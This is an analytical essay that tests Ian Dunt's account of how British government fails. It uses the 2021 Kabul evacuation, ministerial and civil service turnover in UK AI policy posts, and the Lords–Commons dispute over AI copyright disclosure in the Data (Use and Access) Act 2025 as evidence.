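# Ian Dunt on Westminster's failings and what they mean for careers in UK AI policy

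## Dunt's argument and the evacuation of Kabul

The British political journalist Ian Dunt published *How Westminster Works... and Why It Doesn't* in April 2023, drawing on over 100 conversations with people from Parliament, the civil service and the press. He argues that Britain is badly governed because its institutions reward the wrong behaviour. He discussed the argument again with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good through their careers. They recorded the interview on 30 January 2025, and it came out on 2 May. The interview does not discuss AI policy, so any implications for AI are other people's inferences.

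Two experiences led Dunt to write the book. During the late-night Brexit debates, readers asked him who set the timetable for a bill, and he did not know, even after more than ten years of reporting from Parliament. Later, Liz Truss, whom he considers incompetent, served as prime minister for seven weeks in 2022, and he wanted to understand how the system could put someone like her in that position.

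### How British government fits together

Voters elect 650 members of Parliament (MPs) to the House of Commons, one for each constituency, and the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. This system often gives one party a majority of seats with a minority of the votes. The leader of the party that controls the Commons becomes prime minister and picks ministers from the party's MPs and from the second chamber, the House of Lords. Ministers therefore sit in Parliament, and their party usually controls the Commons, whereas in the United States the people who run departments are separate from the people who pass laws.

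A secretary of state is the senior minister who heads a department, with several junior ministers below. The prime minister can appoint, move or dismiss any of these ministers at will. Civil servants work under the ministers, must be politically impartial, and stay when the government changes. The permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in each department. Civil servants advise ministers and carry out their decisions, and ministers answer to Parliament for the results. Ministers also bring in a few special advisers, who are political appointees and do not have to be impartial.

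Most laws start as government bills, which both houses debate and may amend. In the Commons, party managers called whips make sure members vote as the party wants. The Lords are unelected and can revise and delay a bill but seldom stop one. The government has no majority there, and some members, called crossbenchers, belong to no party. Parliament also has select committees, which are permanent cross-party groups of members who take evidence on a policy area and publish reports. The government has to reply to these reports but does not have to follow their recommendations.

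### Institutions, incentives and conduct

Dunt uses "institution" broadly, to cover newspapers, Parliament, and bodies inside Parliament such as select committees. Each sets incentives for the people who work in it, and he told 80,000 Hours that people's conduct will be "more or less virtuous according to the incentives that they operate under". If so, someone new to a post faces the same incentives as their predecessor and will tend to behave the same way. Replacing individuals then changes little, and reformers should work on the rules. Dunt complains that newspapers focus on individuals instead, explaining politics through which ministers have fallen out with each other.

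Dunt's plainest example is an opposition MP who wants to improve a bill. He thinks good law comes from hard scrutiny, in which one person drafts a text and another points out, say, that a law against stirring up hatred needs an exemption for atheist bloggers. But when the government has a large majority and its whips keep it united, an opposition amendment fails however good it is. The MP gains nothing by drafting it carefully or looking for a compromise, and can only stand up and abuse the government, which at least gets attention. Dunt finds the daily shouting in the Commons infantile, but he also thinks it is a sensible response to the position these MPs are in.

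Dunt applies the same reasoning to appointments. A prime minister needs support within the party, so posts go to loyalists, and the whips press for rewards for those who have voted as told. Nobody involved has much reason to ask what a candidate knows about pensions or defence. Civil servants raise their pay mainly by changing jobs, so they become generalists who move between unrelated subjects. Dunt points to one period when the rules changed and conduct changed with them. In the coalition government of 2010 to 2015, David Cameron could not reshuffle ministers without reopening a bargain with the Liberal Democrats, so, Dunt says, he left ministers in place. This is a single case, but it is the right kind of evidence for his thesis, because the politicians were much the same as before.

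### Kabul, August 2021

Dunt's most detailed example is the British evacuation from Afghanistan. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw American troops, and President Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, and the last British personnel left on 28 August. Britain was trying to evacuate its own nationals, Afghans who had worked directly for the British government, and a looser group of judges, journalists, campaigners and others whose support for British aims had put them in danger. Officials called this last group "Special Cases", and Dunt's account is mostly about them.

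Dunt's main witness is Raphael Marshall, a Foreign Office desk officer who joined the Special Cases team on 21 August and later sent Parliament a long account, *Written evidence submitted by Raphael Marshall (AFG0038)*. A second official, Josie Stewart, came forward too. The Foreign Affairs Committee judged the two accounts consistent and highly credible in its inquiry report, *Missing in action* (2022). The committee's chair, Tom Tugendhat, was not a detached observer, because he had sent the team about ten cases himself and Marshall found that nobody had processed them.

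Dunt blames the late preparation on incompetent ministers, a prime minister who kept claiming everything was fine, a civil service with too little expertise to appraise the situation, and a Parliament that could not scrutinise the government effectively. The Foreign Affairs Committee agreed that planning should have begun in February 2020 and found a "total absence of a plan" for the Special Cases. Dominic Raab, then foreign secretary, admitted to an "optimism bias" in the department. He signed off the scheme for the Special Cases on 19 August, four days after the city fell (Dunt says five).

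Dunt overstates some details. He writes that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the Commons that Kabul would never fall. Johnson actually said on 8 July that there was "no military path to victory for the Taliban". Dunt also writes that the Foreign Office advised in July that a takeover was unlikely and that the travel advice could stand. But the department had told Britons in April to consider leaving, and an internal risk report in late July warned that the embassy might have to close. The government's central assessment was that the Taliban would win some months after the withdrawal, though it considered a quick collapse credible. This is arguably worse than Dunt's version, because officials had foreseen the danger and still had no plan for it. In Parliament, a Lords committee had complained in January 2021 that ministers offered little analysis of what an American withdrawal would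 mean.

Dunt compares Britain with France, which he says began evacuating people in May 2021, promised to finish by July, and did. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 81* (2021) supports the first half of this. It records General Philippe Susnjara, head of the French military's operations centre, telling deputies that the centre revised its evacuation plan during 2020 and from late April 2021 recommended that French nationals and eligible Afghans leave. The foreign ministry organised several flights, the last on 17 July. But forty embassy staff stayed behind, and the emergency plan assumed that about 200 people still had to be evacuated.

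When Kabul fell, France had to mount an airlift, as other countries did. Tran (2021), in *The French Air Evacuation Mission in Afghanistan*, reported on 16 August that the first flight was due to be completed that day. The armed forces minister, Florence Parly, told deputies that France had flown 2,834 people to Paris by the 29th, over 2,600 of them Afghans (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 76*, 2021). Before the fall, France had taken in about 1,400 Afghans, more than half of them former local staff and their families who had come under visa schemes going back to 2013. So most of the Afghans France brought out left after the date by which Dunt says the French had finished. France did prepare earlier than Britain, as Dunt's argument requires, but its planners underestimated the task by a factor of more than ten.

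Dunt describes some 5,000 pleas arriving at any given moment, with nobody at the other end. Marshall's figure is for the backlog. Between 21 and 25 August, the Special Cases inbox usually held over 5,000 unread emails, some from early in the month. Senders got an automatic reply saying their request had been "logged". On the afternoon of Saturday 21 August, Marshall was the only person reading the emails. Two colleagues were busy with other tasks, and about four more had not appeared for their shift. From Sunday, about six people worked at a time, but on two nights, as far as Marshall could tell, there was no night shift.

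Dunt's account of officials without knowledge of Afghanistan closely matches the evidence. As far as Marshall knew, nobody on the team had studied the country or worked on it. One shift leader called its people "Afghanis". Marshall's knowledge came largely from a book by Rory Stewart, a former minister. The team could read applications only in English, and it chose between members of a human rights organisation by the names of their departments.

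Dunt blames a civil service that does not reward expertise. Rory Stewart made a similar point to the Foreign Affairs Committee, saying that the Foreign Office had fewer and fewer good linguists and gave its staff less and less reason to stay long in one field. Marshall mainly blames the department's crisis procedure. Staff volunteered for shifts, and a rostering team with no experience of Afghanistan assigned them on the basis of one-line summaries. Marshall's training exercise had been about British tourists stranded in a Jamaican hotel after a hurricane. The Foreign Office did employ research analysts, but the team had no access to one. Better pay for specialists would not by itself have got their knowledge to the people who needed it.

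Dunt says that Raab kept control over who could leave and then would not decide, while civil servants reformatted a table in Microsoft Word. He blames a system that appoints foreign secretaries without asking what they know about foreign affairs. The episode was real but narrower than Dunt's account suggests. Raab had approved broad categories of people, and officials chose the individuals. On 25 August, after the main list had closed, other ministers were sending in final appeals, and the crisis centre passed the exceptional ones to Raab. Marshall says it took several hours to get any response, which was that Raab could not decide on individual cases and needed them all in a well-presented table.

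One of those cases was the family of a senior Afghan soldier. Marshall believes they never got into the airport, and the delay may have contributed. In another, officials did not wait for Raab before telling Kabul to let seven people in. In a report by the diplomatic correspondent Landale, a source close to Raab replied that the major practical difficulty had been checking identities and securing safe passage, not the speed of decisions. Marshall thought Raab had not grasped how little time was left. But Marshall had not grasped it either until the 24th, and judged that most of the crisis centre had a poor picture of conditions at the airport.

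Nowzad, an animal charity in Kabul run by a former British serviceman, Pen Farthing, campaigned in the press to get its staff and animals out. Dunt blames newspapers for preferring a story about dogs to one about the collapse of a country, and the prime minister for following them. Farthing had his own aircraft, but the shortage was of soldiers to bring people through a crowd of some 25,000. Marshall argues that every soldier who escorted animals was unavailable for that work.

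Dunt also says that Johnson took the decision and that the Foreign Affairs Committee found as much, but the committee did not go that far. It reported that several senior officials believed the prime minister had played a role, that nobody had offered a plausible alternative, and that it could not trace the decision. Johnson and the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, both denied making it. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the National Security Adviser, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, told the committee that Nowzad's staff were on the evacuation list and that it would not have been unusual to leave Downing Street out. The committee's chair had seen the submissions that Raab approved, and they named only a general category of charities. The staff could not get into the airport, and Farthing flew out with the animals on 28 August, two days after civilian evacuations had stopped. The government said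 that, because of this timing, no animal had taken priority over a person. But the admiral in charge of the operation said that Nowzad had taken up most of his time on the day it was cleared.

Better administration would have saved some of the Special Cases, though not most. Marshall estimates that between 75,000 and 150,000 people applied, counting dependants, and thinks that by 21 August the great majority would be left behind whatever London did. Of the 1,190 people the team called forward, 483 got out. Dunt says Britain left these people in Afghanistan "due to our failure of preparation", whereas Marshall complains that the few places went to the wrong people, and too slowly.

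Ministers defended the operation as a whole. Cleverly (2022), answering for the government in the Commons, credited "many months of planning" with bringing out more than 15,000 people in a fortnight. That is a fair reply about British nationals, who made up over half of the total, and to some extent about former employees, for whom a scheme had been open since April. However, it does not address criticism of how the Special Cases were handled. Forces News reported that the Foreign Office later conceded "many shortcomings" and apologised for giving the committee misleading evidence, which it said it had done inadvertently.

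### Objections to the thesis

Dunt conceded the book's most obvious weakness to 80,000 Hours, which is that it leaves no role for the individual. He said competence and decency do make some difference, even where incentives work against them. The evacuation of Kabul supports this point. Johnson, Raab and the Foreign Office's permanent secretary, Sir Philip Barton, were all on leave when the city fell. The two politicians came back that day and Barton on 26 August, when civilian evacuations ended. No obvious incentive kept Barton away. Marshall signed up for the Saturday shift out of a sense of duty, and a junior minister, Lord Ahmad, lent the team people from his own office because he could see it was in trouble.

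However, the outcome of their efforts supports Dunt's argument. Ahmad could make requests of the crisis centre but had no clear authority to instruct it. Marshall and one of Ahmad's aides sent a short list of the most urgent cases to the Home Office for security checks, where it seems to have been lost. The Foreign Office had also let thousands of emails pile up in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic stranded British travellers abroad. It held reviews afterwards, but emails piled up again eighteen months later during the Kabul evacuation.

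A more serious problem for Dunt's argument is that departments under the same political system performed differently. The Ministry of Defence says it began planning the evacuation in January 2020. It chose its Special Cases on the recommendation of senior officers, a method Marshall thought considerably more rigorous than the Foreign Office's. It had failures too, including badly underestimating how many former employees would need to leave. But its civil servants face much the same pay rules as diplomats, so those rules cannot explain the difference. Other rules might, since the army could order soldiers to work nights while the Foreign Office only asked for volunteers. The evacuation is stronger evidence that organisation shapes conduct than it is for Dunt's claim about careers.

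Wiblin questions Dunt's remedies, observing that Dunt often shows the system rewarding a person for doing harm and then appeals to that same person to do good at their own expense. If incentives are as strong as Dunt says, such appeals should fail. Dunt's account of 10 Downing Street raises a related puzzle. The building is a cramped town house where teams that ought to sit together work on separate floors. Prime ministers suffer from this and have the power to move, and their chiefs of staff have been trying to get them out since the 1960s. Asked why they stay, Dunt says it is sentimentality. He may well be right, but that explanation relies on habit and feeling, so his argument does not rest on incentives alone.

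Wiblin also asks whether Britain is badly governed by world standards. Dunt says that the countries he admires, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, are all struggling with populism but make better laws because their governments have to bargain for votes. On Kabul, the comparison with other countries is mixed. Susnjara described the fall of the city as a strategic surprise for all the allies and said that European governments had not coordinated beforehand. Britain flew out about 15,000 people, while Germany and Italy flew out about 5,000 each, according to figures a French deputy gave in the Assemblée nationale. But one group that was helping Afghans to escape told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the Danish, German, French and Canadian governments had all been easier to work with than the Foreign Office, and that many Western governments had been clear about whom they wanted to bring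 out first.

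## Turnover among ministers and officials in charge of AI

Dunt blames much of the ignorance he found in Whitehall on constant movement between jobs. He thinks ministers and officials leave their posts just as they become useful, for reasons unrelated to their policy area. AI policy is a convenient place to test this claim, because Britain has had a minister for it only since 2023 and few people have held the post.

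### Why people move

Loyalty affects when ministers leave a post as well as who gets one. Dunt told 80,000 Hours that a prime minister in trouble can use a reshuffle to punish disloyal colleagues and keep everybody else nervous. The cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, sits in on the reshuffle and may warn that a candidate is weak on detail and needs a careful junior minister alongside. A whip may then object that the proposed junior minister has not been loyal enough.

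Dunt thinks that in a subject as hard as pensions, a new minister knows nothing for six months, begins to understand it after a year and is competent after two. He also thinks ministers typically last about two years in the job. His most extreme example is housing, which by his count had 25 ministers between the turn of the millennium and the start of 2025.

Officials move mainly for pay, and the pressure to move grew after the financial crisis, when governments froze pay for those who stayed in a role. Dunt describes people who become expert in negotiating rail franchises or installing IT systems, then must either give up that work or stay on about £30,000. Civil service culture also encourages them to move, because it sees a high flyer as someone who has spent a year or two each on benefits, Europe and defence contracts. Theresa May stayed at the Home Office for six years (Dunt says five)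 and, in his view, became the department's institutional memory because her officials kept leaving.

### How fast officials leave

Wiblin quoted three figures from Dunt's book. Treasury turnover can reach about 25% a year, permanent secretaries average two years and nine months in post, and in 2018 staff in the Treasury's spending team had been in their posts for a median of 11 months. The Treasury figures originally came from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.

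Suppose 100 officials work on a policy, a quarter of them leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go. Then 75 of the original group remain after one year, 56 after two and 42 after three. But if the same 25 junior posts emptied every year while the senior people stayed, 75 of the original 100 would still be there after three years.

The 11-month median implies much faster movement. On the same assumption, half the staff in a team of stable size would change posts every 11 months, and only about one in ten would still be in the same job after three years. Both figures can be right, because someone who moves from health spending to transport spending leaves the health team but not the Treasury. Recent growth also lowers a team's median, so staff may have changed posts less often in 2018 than the median implies.

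These numbers are several years old, but the current cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, still regards turnover as a problem. In June 2026 she told MPs that the pay incentives behind it were "crazy" (Markson, 2026, *Curiosity and ‘crazy’ pay incentives*). Her predecessor, Sir Chris Wormald, lasted about 14 months, the shortest tenure of any cabinet secretary, according to Thomas and Keenan's *Keir Starmer’s next cabinet secretary must learn the lessons*. Starmer had appointed him in December 2024 to rewire the British state. According to *Civil Service Reform 28*, part of an online history of Whitehall reform, there were reports by July 2025 that Starmer regretted the choice because Wormald seemed too attached to the way things were.

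### The ministers since 2023

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, and a month later one of its junior ministers took on AI.

| Post | Minister | Started | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology secretary | Michelle Donelan | February 2023 | Marketing; had overseen digital policy as culture secretary |
| | Chloe Smith | April 2023 | Covered Donelan's maternity leave until July; former work and pensions secretary |
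| | Peter Kyle | July 2024 | Aid and charity work; had shadowed the post in opposition |
| | Liz Kendall | September 2025 | Health policy; former work and pensions secretary |
| AI minister | Viscount Camrose | March 2023 | Hereditary peer who joined the Lords in 2022 |
| | Feryal Clark | July 2024 | MP since 2019; trained in bioinformatics |
| | Kanishka Narayan | September 2025 | MP since 2024; former civil servant and technology investor |

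DSIT lasted just over 41 months. Even without counting Smith, its secretaries of state averaged less than 14 months each. Camrose and Clark averaged 15 months as AI minister, and Narayan has now served about as long. Dunt reckons that ministers at that stage are only starting to understand the job.

The causes are more mixed than he suggests. Donelan and Camrose left office because the Conservatives lost the general election of July 2024. Kyle and Clark lost their posts in September 2025, when Starmer reshuffled his ministers after his deputy, Angela Rayner, resigned. Kyle moved to the business department. DSIT disappeared after Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister. Britain has had three prime ministers since the department opened, which would have broken up any ministerial team.

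Dunt's claim that nobody asks what a prospective minister knows is too strong for the posts covering AI. Kyle had spent ten months shadowing the job, and Narayan knew both the industry and Whitehall. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, was given a seat in the Lords so that he could become science minister in 2024. Wiblin predicted that if a high-minded prime minister filled whole ministries with outside experts in this way, MPs would quickly remove that leader because they want those jobs themselves. Starmer's appointment of Vallance took only one job from MPs, and few of them were likely to fight over it.

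Most of the public evidence on turnover among AI officials comes from individual careers. DSIT's first permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, left in 2025 after about two and a half years, close to the average that Wiblin quoted. Jade Leung stepped back from two full-time roles at the end of September 2026, as the prime minister's AI adviser and as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason, rather than pay. She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises on security, so the government has kept some of her knowledge.

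Ollie Ilott's career fits Dunt's argument less well. Before 2023 he had worked on Brexit, the pandemic and the prime minister's domestic business, the sort of career Dunt complains about. He then became the first director of the AI Safety Institute and has worked on AI since. His career shows that a generalist can stay in one field, though a few careers are not enough to establish a turnover rate.

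### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham merged most of DSIT with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) noted on 21 July that initial reports left it unclear where the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, would go. A day later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the Digital Service, telecoms and online safety to the culture department, and science and innovation to the business department. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute moved to the centre of government, where a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet brings together Number 10, the core of the Cabinet Office and an AI Taskforce.

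Responsibility for the Taskforce is complicated. Narayan leads it and attends Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce reports to him and to Romeo. Vallance, who had stepped down as science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce sits in the new office with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state. In August, Ilott, a director general (the rank below permanent secretary), became the official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

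As of December 2026, Narayan is the minister responsible for AI policy, and Burnham makes the final decisions. But concerns about what chatbots say to children go to the culture department, and concerns about research funding go to the business department.

The best argument for the change is that AI affects every department, and a technology secretary has little power over colleagues. A prime minister can settle a dispute between, say, the health and business departments. A minister at Cabinet also now works only on AI, whereas the technology secretary had to cover telecoms, science and much else as well. The Cabinet Office cites the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as a model because it was small and had direct access to the prime minister.

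The AI Taskforce is less like the Vaccine Taskforce than it seems. The Vaccine Taskforce had to find, buy and secure vaccines, and everyone could tell whether it had succeeded. The AI Taskforce is supposed to raise growth, improve public services and direct the government's whole AI strategy, and those aims can conflict. It has also lost some of its natural partners. The Cabinet Office now leads on the use of AI across the civil service, while the Digital Service, whose engineers would have to make much of that AI work, belongs to the culture department. Officials also have to spend time moving staff and budgets.

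A more lasting danger is that the Taskforce now depends on one politician. Dunt and Wiblin discussed how the policy, strategy and delivery units around prime ministers have come and gone depending on how much interest each leader took in them. Departments can be abolished too, as DSIT was, but that takes more effort. If Burnham's successor cares less about AI, the Taskforce could gradually weaken without any announcement.

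The new office addresses part of Dunt's complaint about Number 10. He objects to both the cramped building and how people work in it. Because teams cannot sit together, staff loiter near the prime minister in the hope of joining the conversation, and choose desks that get them seen or keep rivals out. He thinks the Cabinet Office's roughly 2,000 staff are enough if prime ministers organise them properly. Formally combining Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office is a step towards that.

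The July announcement, however, does not move the prime minister's staff out of the town house. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, once set up a team in the Cabinet Office, about five minutes away, and Dunt says that even this distance ruined communication when decisions took seconds. Dunt cites the delivery unit that Michael Barber ran during Tony Blair's second term as an example of what works. Barber told failing departments the truth in plain language, but made it a rule to leave each meeting on better terms than before. He also asked departments for research only when it would be useful to them. Dunt credits this approach with shorter waits in emergency departments and better literacy in schools. A merged office could copy Barber's methods, but merging the offices will not by itself make staff work this way.

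### Would coalitions keep ministers in place?

Dunt's most ambitious remedy is proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. One party would then rarely govern alone, so most prime ministers would be as constrained as Cameron was in the 2010 to 2015 coalition, when Dunt says the churn "just stopped".

The coalition nearly stopped turnover at the top. The chancellor, the home secretary, the business secretary and the work and pensions secretary all served the full five years. Turnover continued lower down. Cameron held large reshuffles in 2012 and 2014, and four people in turn held the housing brief, Dunt's favourite example: Grant Shapps, Mark Prisk, Kris Hopkins and Brandon Lewis. The bargain with the Liberal Democrats protected the balance between the parties, but Cameron could still replace one Conservative with another. A similar coalition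 might have kept Kyle in post in 2025, but it would have done less to protect Clark.

Coalitions also collapse. Italy has had more than sixty governments since the Second World War, and Dunt accepts it as a counterexample to the idea that proportional systems govern better. He also acknowledges that voters may find the same person running the finance ministry whichever party they choose. He makes a smaller proposal to add a line to the Ministerial Code, the rulebook for ministers' conduct, stating that ministers should have expertise in their area. A prime minister who ignored this would then face embarrassing questions. Wiblin suggests making leaders harder to remove, so that they would need fewer loyalists. Dunt doubts this would help because, in his experience, prime ministers leave when colleagues tell them they have lost support, regardless of the rules.

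### Sixty years of trying to keep experts

Reforming the civil service looks easier, since it needs no change in how people vote. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 sought to end patronage by recommending exams for entry, promotion on merit and a common footing for first appointments. Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, her lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, said the common footing established the idea of the generalist.

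In 1968 Lord Fulton's committee criticised the civil service's faith in the gifted all-rounder as outdated and called for more specialists, including scientists, with real authority. Harold Wilson's government responded by setting up a Civil Service Department and a training college. Margaret Thatcher abolished the department in 1981, and the coalition closed the college's successor in 2012. Hill (2026) observes in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that passages of Fulton's report could be mistaken for something written today.

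Dunt counts more than ten later attempts to pay people for skills. One of the most effective came from a very senior Treasury official, but even that official lacked the powers to make it last. Dunt thinks these schemes failed because each depended on one person's enthusiasm and seemed alien to colleagues, and because nobody judged permanent secretaries on the results. Prime ministers also had little time for the subject, since better officials might take years to improve services, while voters notice problems like potholes immediately.

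Romeo's diagnosis is close to Dunt's. She said that almost every problem the state faces involves "setting incentives and systems". According to EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026), she also argued that the pay rules make a transfer the quickest way to get a pay rise. The government has set aside 1% of the senior civil service pay bill for performance-related rises, and a wider review is due before summer 2027.

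This is a small start. If departments gave the money to one senior official in ten, each would get a pay rise of about 10%, which might persuade some to stay. But the money rewards performance rather than subject knowledge, and only the top grades can get it, whereas the people Dunt describes are trying to live in London on £30,000. The Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* called for urgent reform to follow the lecture.

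The government pays for AI expertise in particular jobs. In July 2026 it offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote and track the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). An official with the same knowledge elsewhere in Whitehall would have to move to that post to earn that salary.

Dunt would therefore have each permanent secretary set a sensible turnover rate for their department and be held accountable for meeting it. This would cost almost nothing, and it addresses the lack of follow-through that made earlier schemes fail. But permanent secretaries who stay for under three years will often have left before the results are clear, and in DSIT's case the department no longer exists either. They could also meet the target by blocking transfers, which would trap good people and do nothing about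 bad ones, so lower turnover would be an improvement only if the right people were staying. Hill complains that poor performers already move from team to team. He would require a reference from the current line manager for moves between departments, and base moves within a department on the latest performance reports.

### The case for moving people

Some turnover is useful. Dunt thinks that people who stay in a job for more than about eight years begin to "calcify" and stop listening to new ideas, and he says officials in several European countries stay too long. AI policy carries a further risk because a handful of companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and an official who deals with the same few people at those companies for a decade may come to share their views.

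Generalists also have skills that specialists lack, such as getting a proposal past the Treasury or turning it into a workable bill. The Institute for Government's *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome* quotes Vallance, a scientist by training, as saying that there is such a thing as "a professional specialist in policy". Someone with those skills can be useful to an AI team from the first week, if others on the team know the subject.

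Romeo wants more moves between central government and the wider public sector, and expects them to become normal, according to Civil Service World's *Moves between central government and wider public sector ‘will become the norm’* (2026). That need not conflict with her complaint about churn. The usual turnover figures count all departures alike, but an official who leaves the AI Taskforce to introduce AI in a hospital trust, and later comes back, will know more about AI policy than before. One who leaves the Taskforce after three years to work on pensions cannot use what they learned there in the new job.

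## How Parliament examined the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

If ministers and officials often know little about their subject, Parliament ought to catch their mistakes. Dunt thinks the Commons seldom does this and the unelected Lords do it far better. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a useful test of both claims. Most of it concerns how organisations may use data, but the two houses spent the first half of 2025 disagreeing over whether AI companies should have to tell writers, musicians and other copyright owners which works they had used to train their models.

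### Why the Commons reads bills badly

Dunt traces the problem to how people become MPs. A party approves candidates, a local committee shortens the list, and local party members choose from it, often with about a dozen people in the room. He thinks these members reward years of delivering leaflets and hostility to other parties. In 2009 the Conservatives let every voter in one constituency help choose the candidate. About a quarter took part, and they chose Sarah Wollaston, a doctor who promised to work across party lines. Dunt, who is on the left, came to rate her above anyone else in Parliament. He says the party cancelled the experiment immediately, though it held a similar vote later that year, in which Caroline Dinenage was chosen.

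MPs have little control over their work. The leader of the Commons, a minister, announces each Thursday what they will debate and for how long. Most stages of a bill get a day, in practice about five hours, even if the bill covers knives, protests and encrypted messages. MPs vote by walking through one of two lobbies. Each vote takes about 20 minutes, so they have time to vote on only a few amendments. Dunt told 80,000 Hours that if he could have only one reform besides a new voting system, he would let the Commons set its own timetable. He would also double the time for almost every stage, which would leave room for about 20 bills a year.

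Whips choose the MPs who read a bill line by line at committee stage. Dunt wants MPs to elect these committees and keep them in place between elections, so that members can learn a subject. He also thinks the whips benefit because parliamentary procedure is obscure. The rules come from Acts, some 200 pages of standing orders, old rulings by speakers, and unwritten customs. MPs who get lost ask a whip, who tells them which lobby to walk through. Procedure seems to confuse even an experienced journalist like Dunt, who says the rulings are in Hansard. Hansard is the record of debates, and the guide to procedure is a book called *Erskine May*.

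Sam Freedman, who advised Michael Gove at the education department, gives a similar account from inside government in the Hansard Society's *Parliament's role in a failed state* (2024). He recalls his colleagues seeing Parliament as a barrier to get past quickly. In 2010 they took a bill on academy schools through the Commons using procedures that governments usually keep for emergencies. But Freedman doubts extra time alone would help much, because nobody trains MPs to read bills. He wants committees to examine every bill in draft. He also says MPs rebel much more often than they did 30 to 50 years ago, which does not fit Dunt's picture of obedient MPs very well.

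### Laws that ministers write themselves

When the lawyers who draft bills have too little time, they leave gaps for ministers to fill later through delegated legislation. This has the force of law, but Parliament usually cannot amend it, only accept or reject it. The Commons last rejected a piece of delegated legislation in 1979.

Dunt's example is a 2018 healthcare bill. Ministers wanted patients to keep their existing rights to treatment in Europe if Britain left the EU without a deal, but their bill let the health secretary pay for healthcare anywhere in the world. A Lords committee pointed out that this could include all mental health care in Arizona. Dunt thinks a minister and a drafter wrote it this way to make their own lives easier, not as part of a plot.

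His account in the interview leaves out what happened next. Under pressure from the Lords, the government limited the bill to European countries, and Parliament passed it in that form in 2019. Three years later, another Act extended the arrangements to the rest of the world.

Lord Goodman, a Conservative peer who sits on a committee that checks such powers, shares Dunt's worry. In Hansard Society's *Is Parliament at the root of the country's problems?* (2025), he describes ministers asking for powers to carry out policies they have not yet worked out. He suspects they do this because they know the Commons no longer scrutinises bills thoroughly.

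### Why Dunt prefers the Lords and select committees

Crossbenchers often get their seats after careers in law, science, business or charities, and they can stay away when they know nothing about a subject. Peers also set their own timetable, so they can spend six days on a bill if they think it needs six. Since the government has no majority in the Lords, ministers have to persuade peers. Dunt says party peers who dislike a policy rarely vote against it and stay at home instead.

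Dunt also thinks it helps that journalists ignore the Lords, because ministers can then give way without looking weak. They usually do this by rewriting a peer's amendment and presenting it as their own. Select committees have a similar advantage, because their members agree reports in private, away from the whips. Members also get to know a subject by working on it for years.

Freedman agrees that ministers fear select committees more than ordinary questions in the Commons, but found the committees too gentle. Gove's advisers would prepare him for a committee appearance by asking him harder questions than the MPs later did.

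The Lords can also react quickly. On 22 July, a day after news of DSIT's abolition broke, peers heard an urgent question about it (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

### Five defeats in the Lords

Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign on AI and copyright, is close to Dunt's ideal peer. She is a crossbencher and film director who chairs the 5Rights Foundation, a campaign group for children's rights online, and advises an AI ethics institute at Oxford. The government was consulting on a plan to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Kidron wanted developers to disclose what they used, because owners cannot enforce their rights if they do not know who has copied their work. In January 2025 peers backed her first set of amendments by 145 votes to 126, according to Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright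 from AI* (2025).

The government removed her clauses at the Commons committee stage in March. MPs later voted down a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore them, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. Ministers instead offered an economic impact assessment and a report on how developers use copyright works, both due within 12 months of the Act.

Sir Chris Bryant, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, said it was "never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright", the law firm Wiggin reported. But on 7 May he had added copyright and AI to the bill's formal title, and TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records that MPs agreed without a vote.

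The bill then went back and forth between the houses, which Parliament calls ping-pong. The texts in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* show that Kidron asked for less in each of the first three rounds.

| Date in 2025 | House | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Lords | Ministers must draft rules within 12 months that make AI companies publish what they trained on, with penalties (amendment 49B) | Passed, 272 to 125 |
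| 14 May | Commons | Reject 49B | Passed, 297 to 168 |
| 19 May | Lords | Ministers must draft looser rules within six months of their own report, with penalties optional (49D) | Passed, 289 to 118 |
| 22 May | Commons | Reject 49D | Passed, 195 to 124 |
| 2 June | Lords | Ministers must publish only a statement and a draft bill, within three months of their report (49F) | Passed, 242 to 116 |
| 3 June | Commons | Reject 49F | Passed, 317 to 185 |
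| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | Passed, 221 to 116 |

In the first two rounds, the Commons did not have to answer Kidron's arguments. It has the final say on tax and spending, a right called financial privilege, and can refuse a Lords amendment simply because it would cost money. UK Parliament's *Commons Insistence and Disagreement with Lords Amendments with Reasons* shows that MPs gave this as their only reason for rejecting 49B. By convention, peers do not insist on an amendment rejected for that reason.

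MPs rejected 49F, saying that the statement was unnecessary and that three months was too soon to require a draft bill. They had to give reasons other than cost because a draft bill would not in itself cost much.

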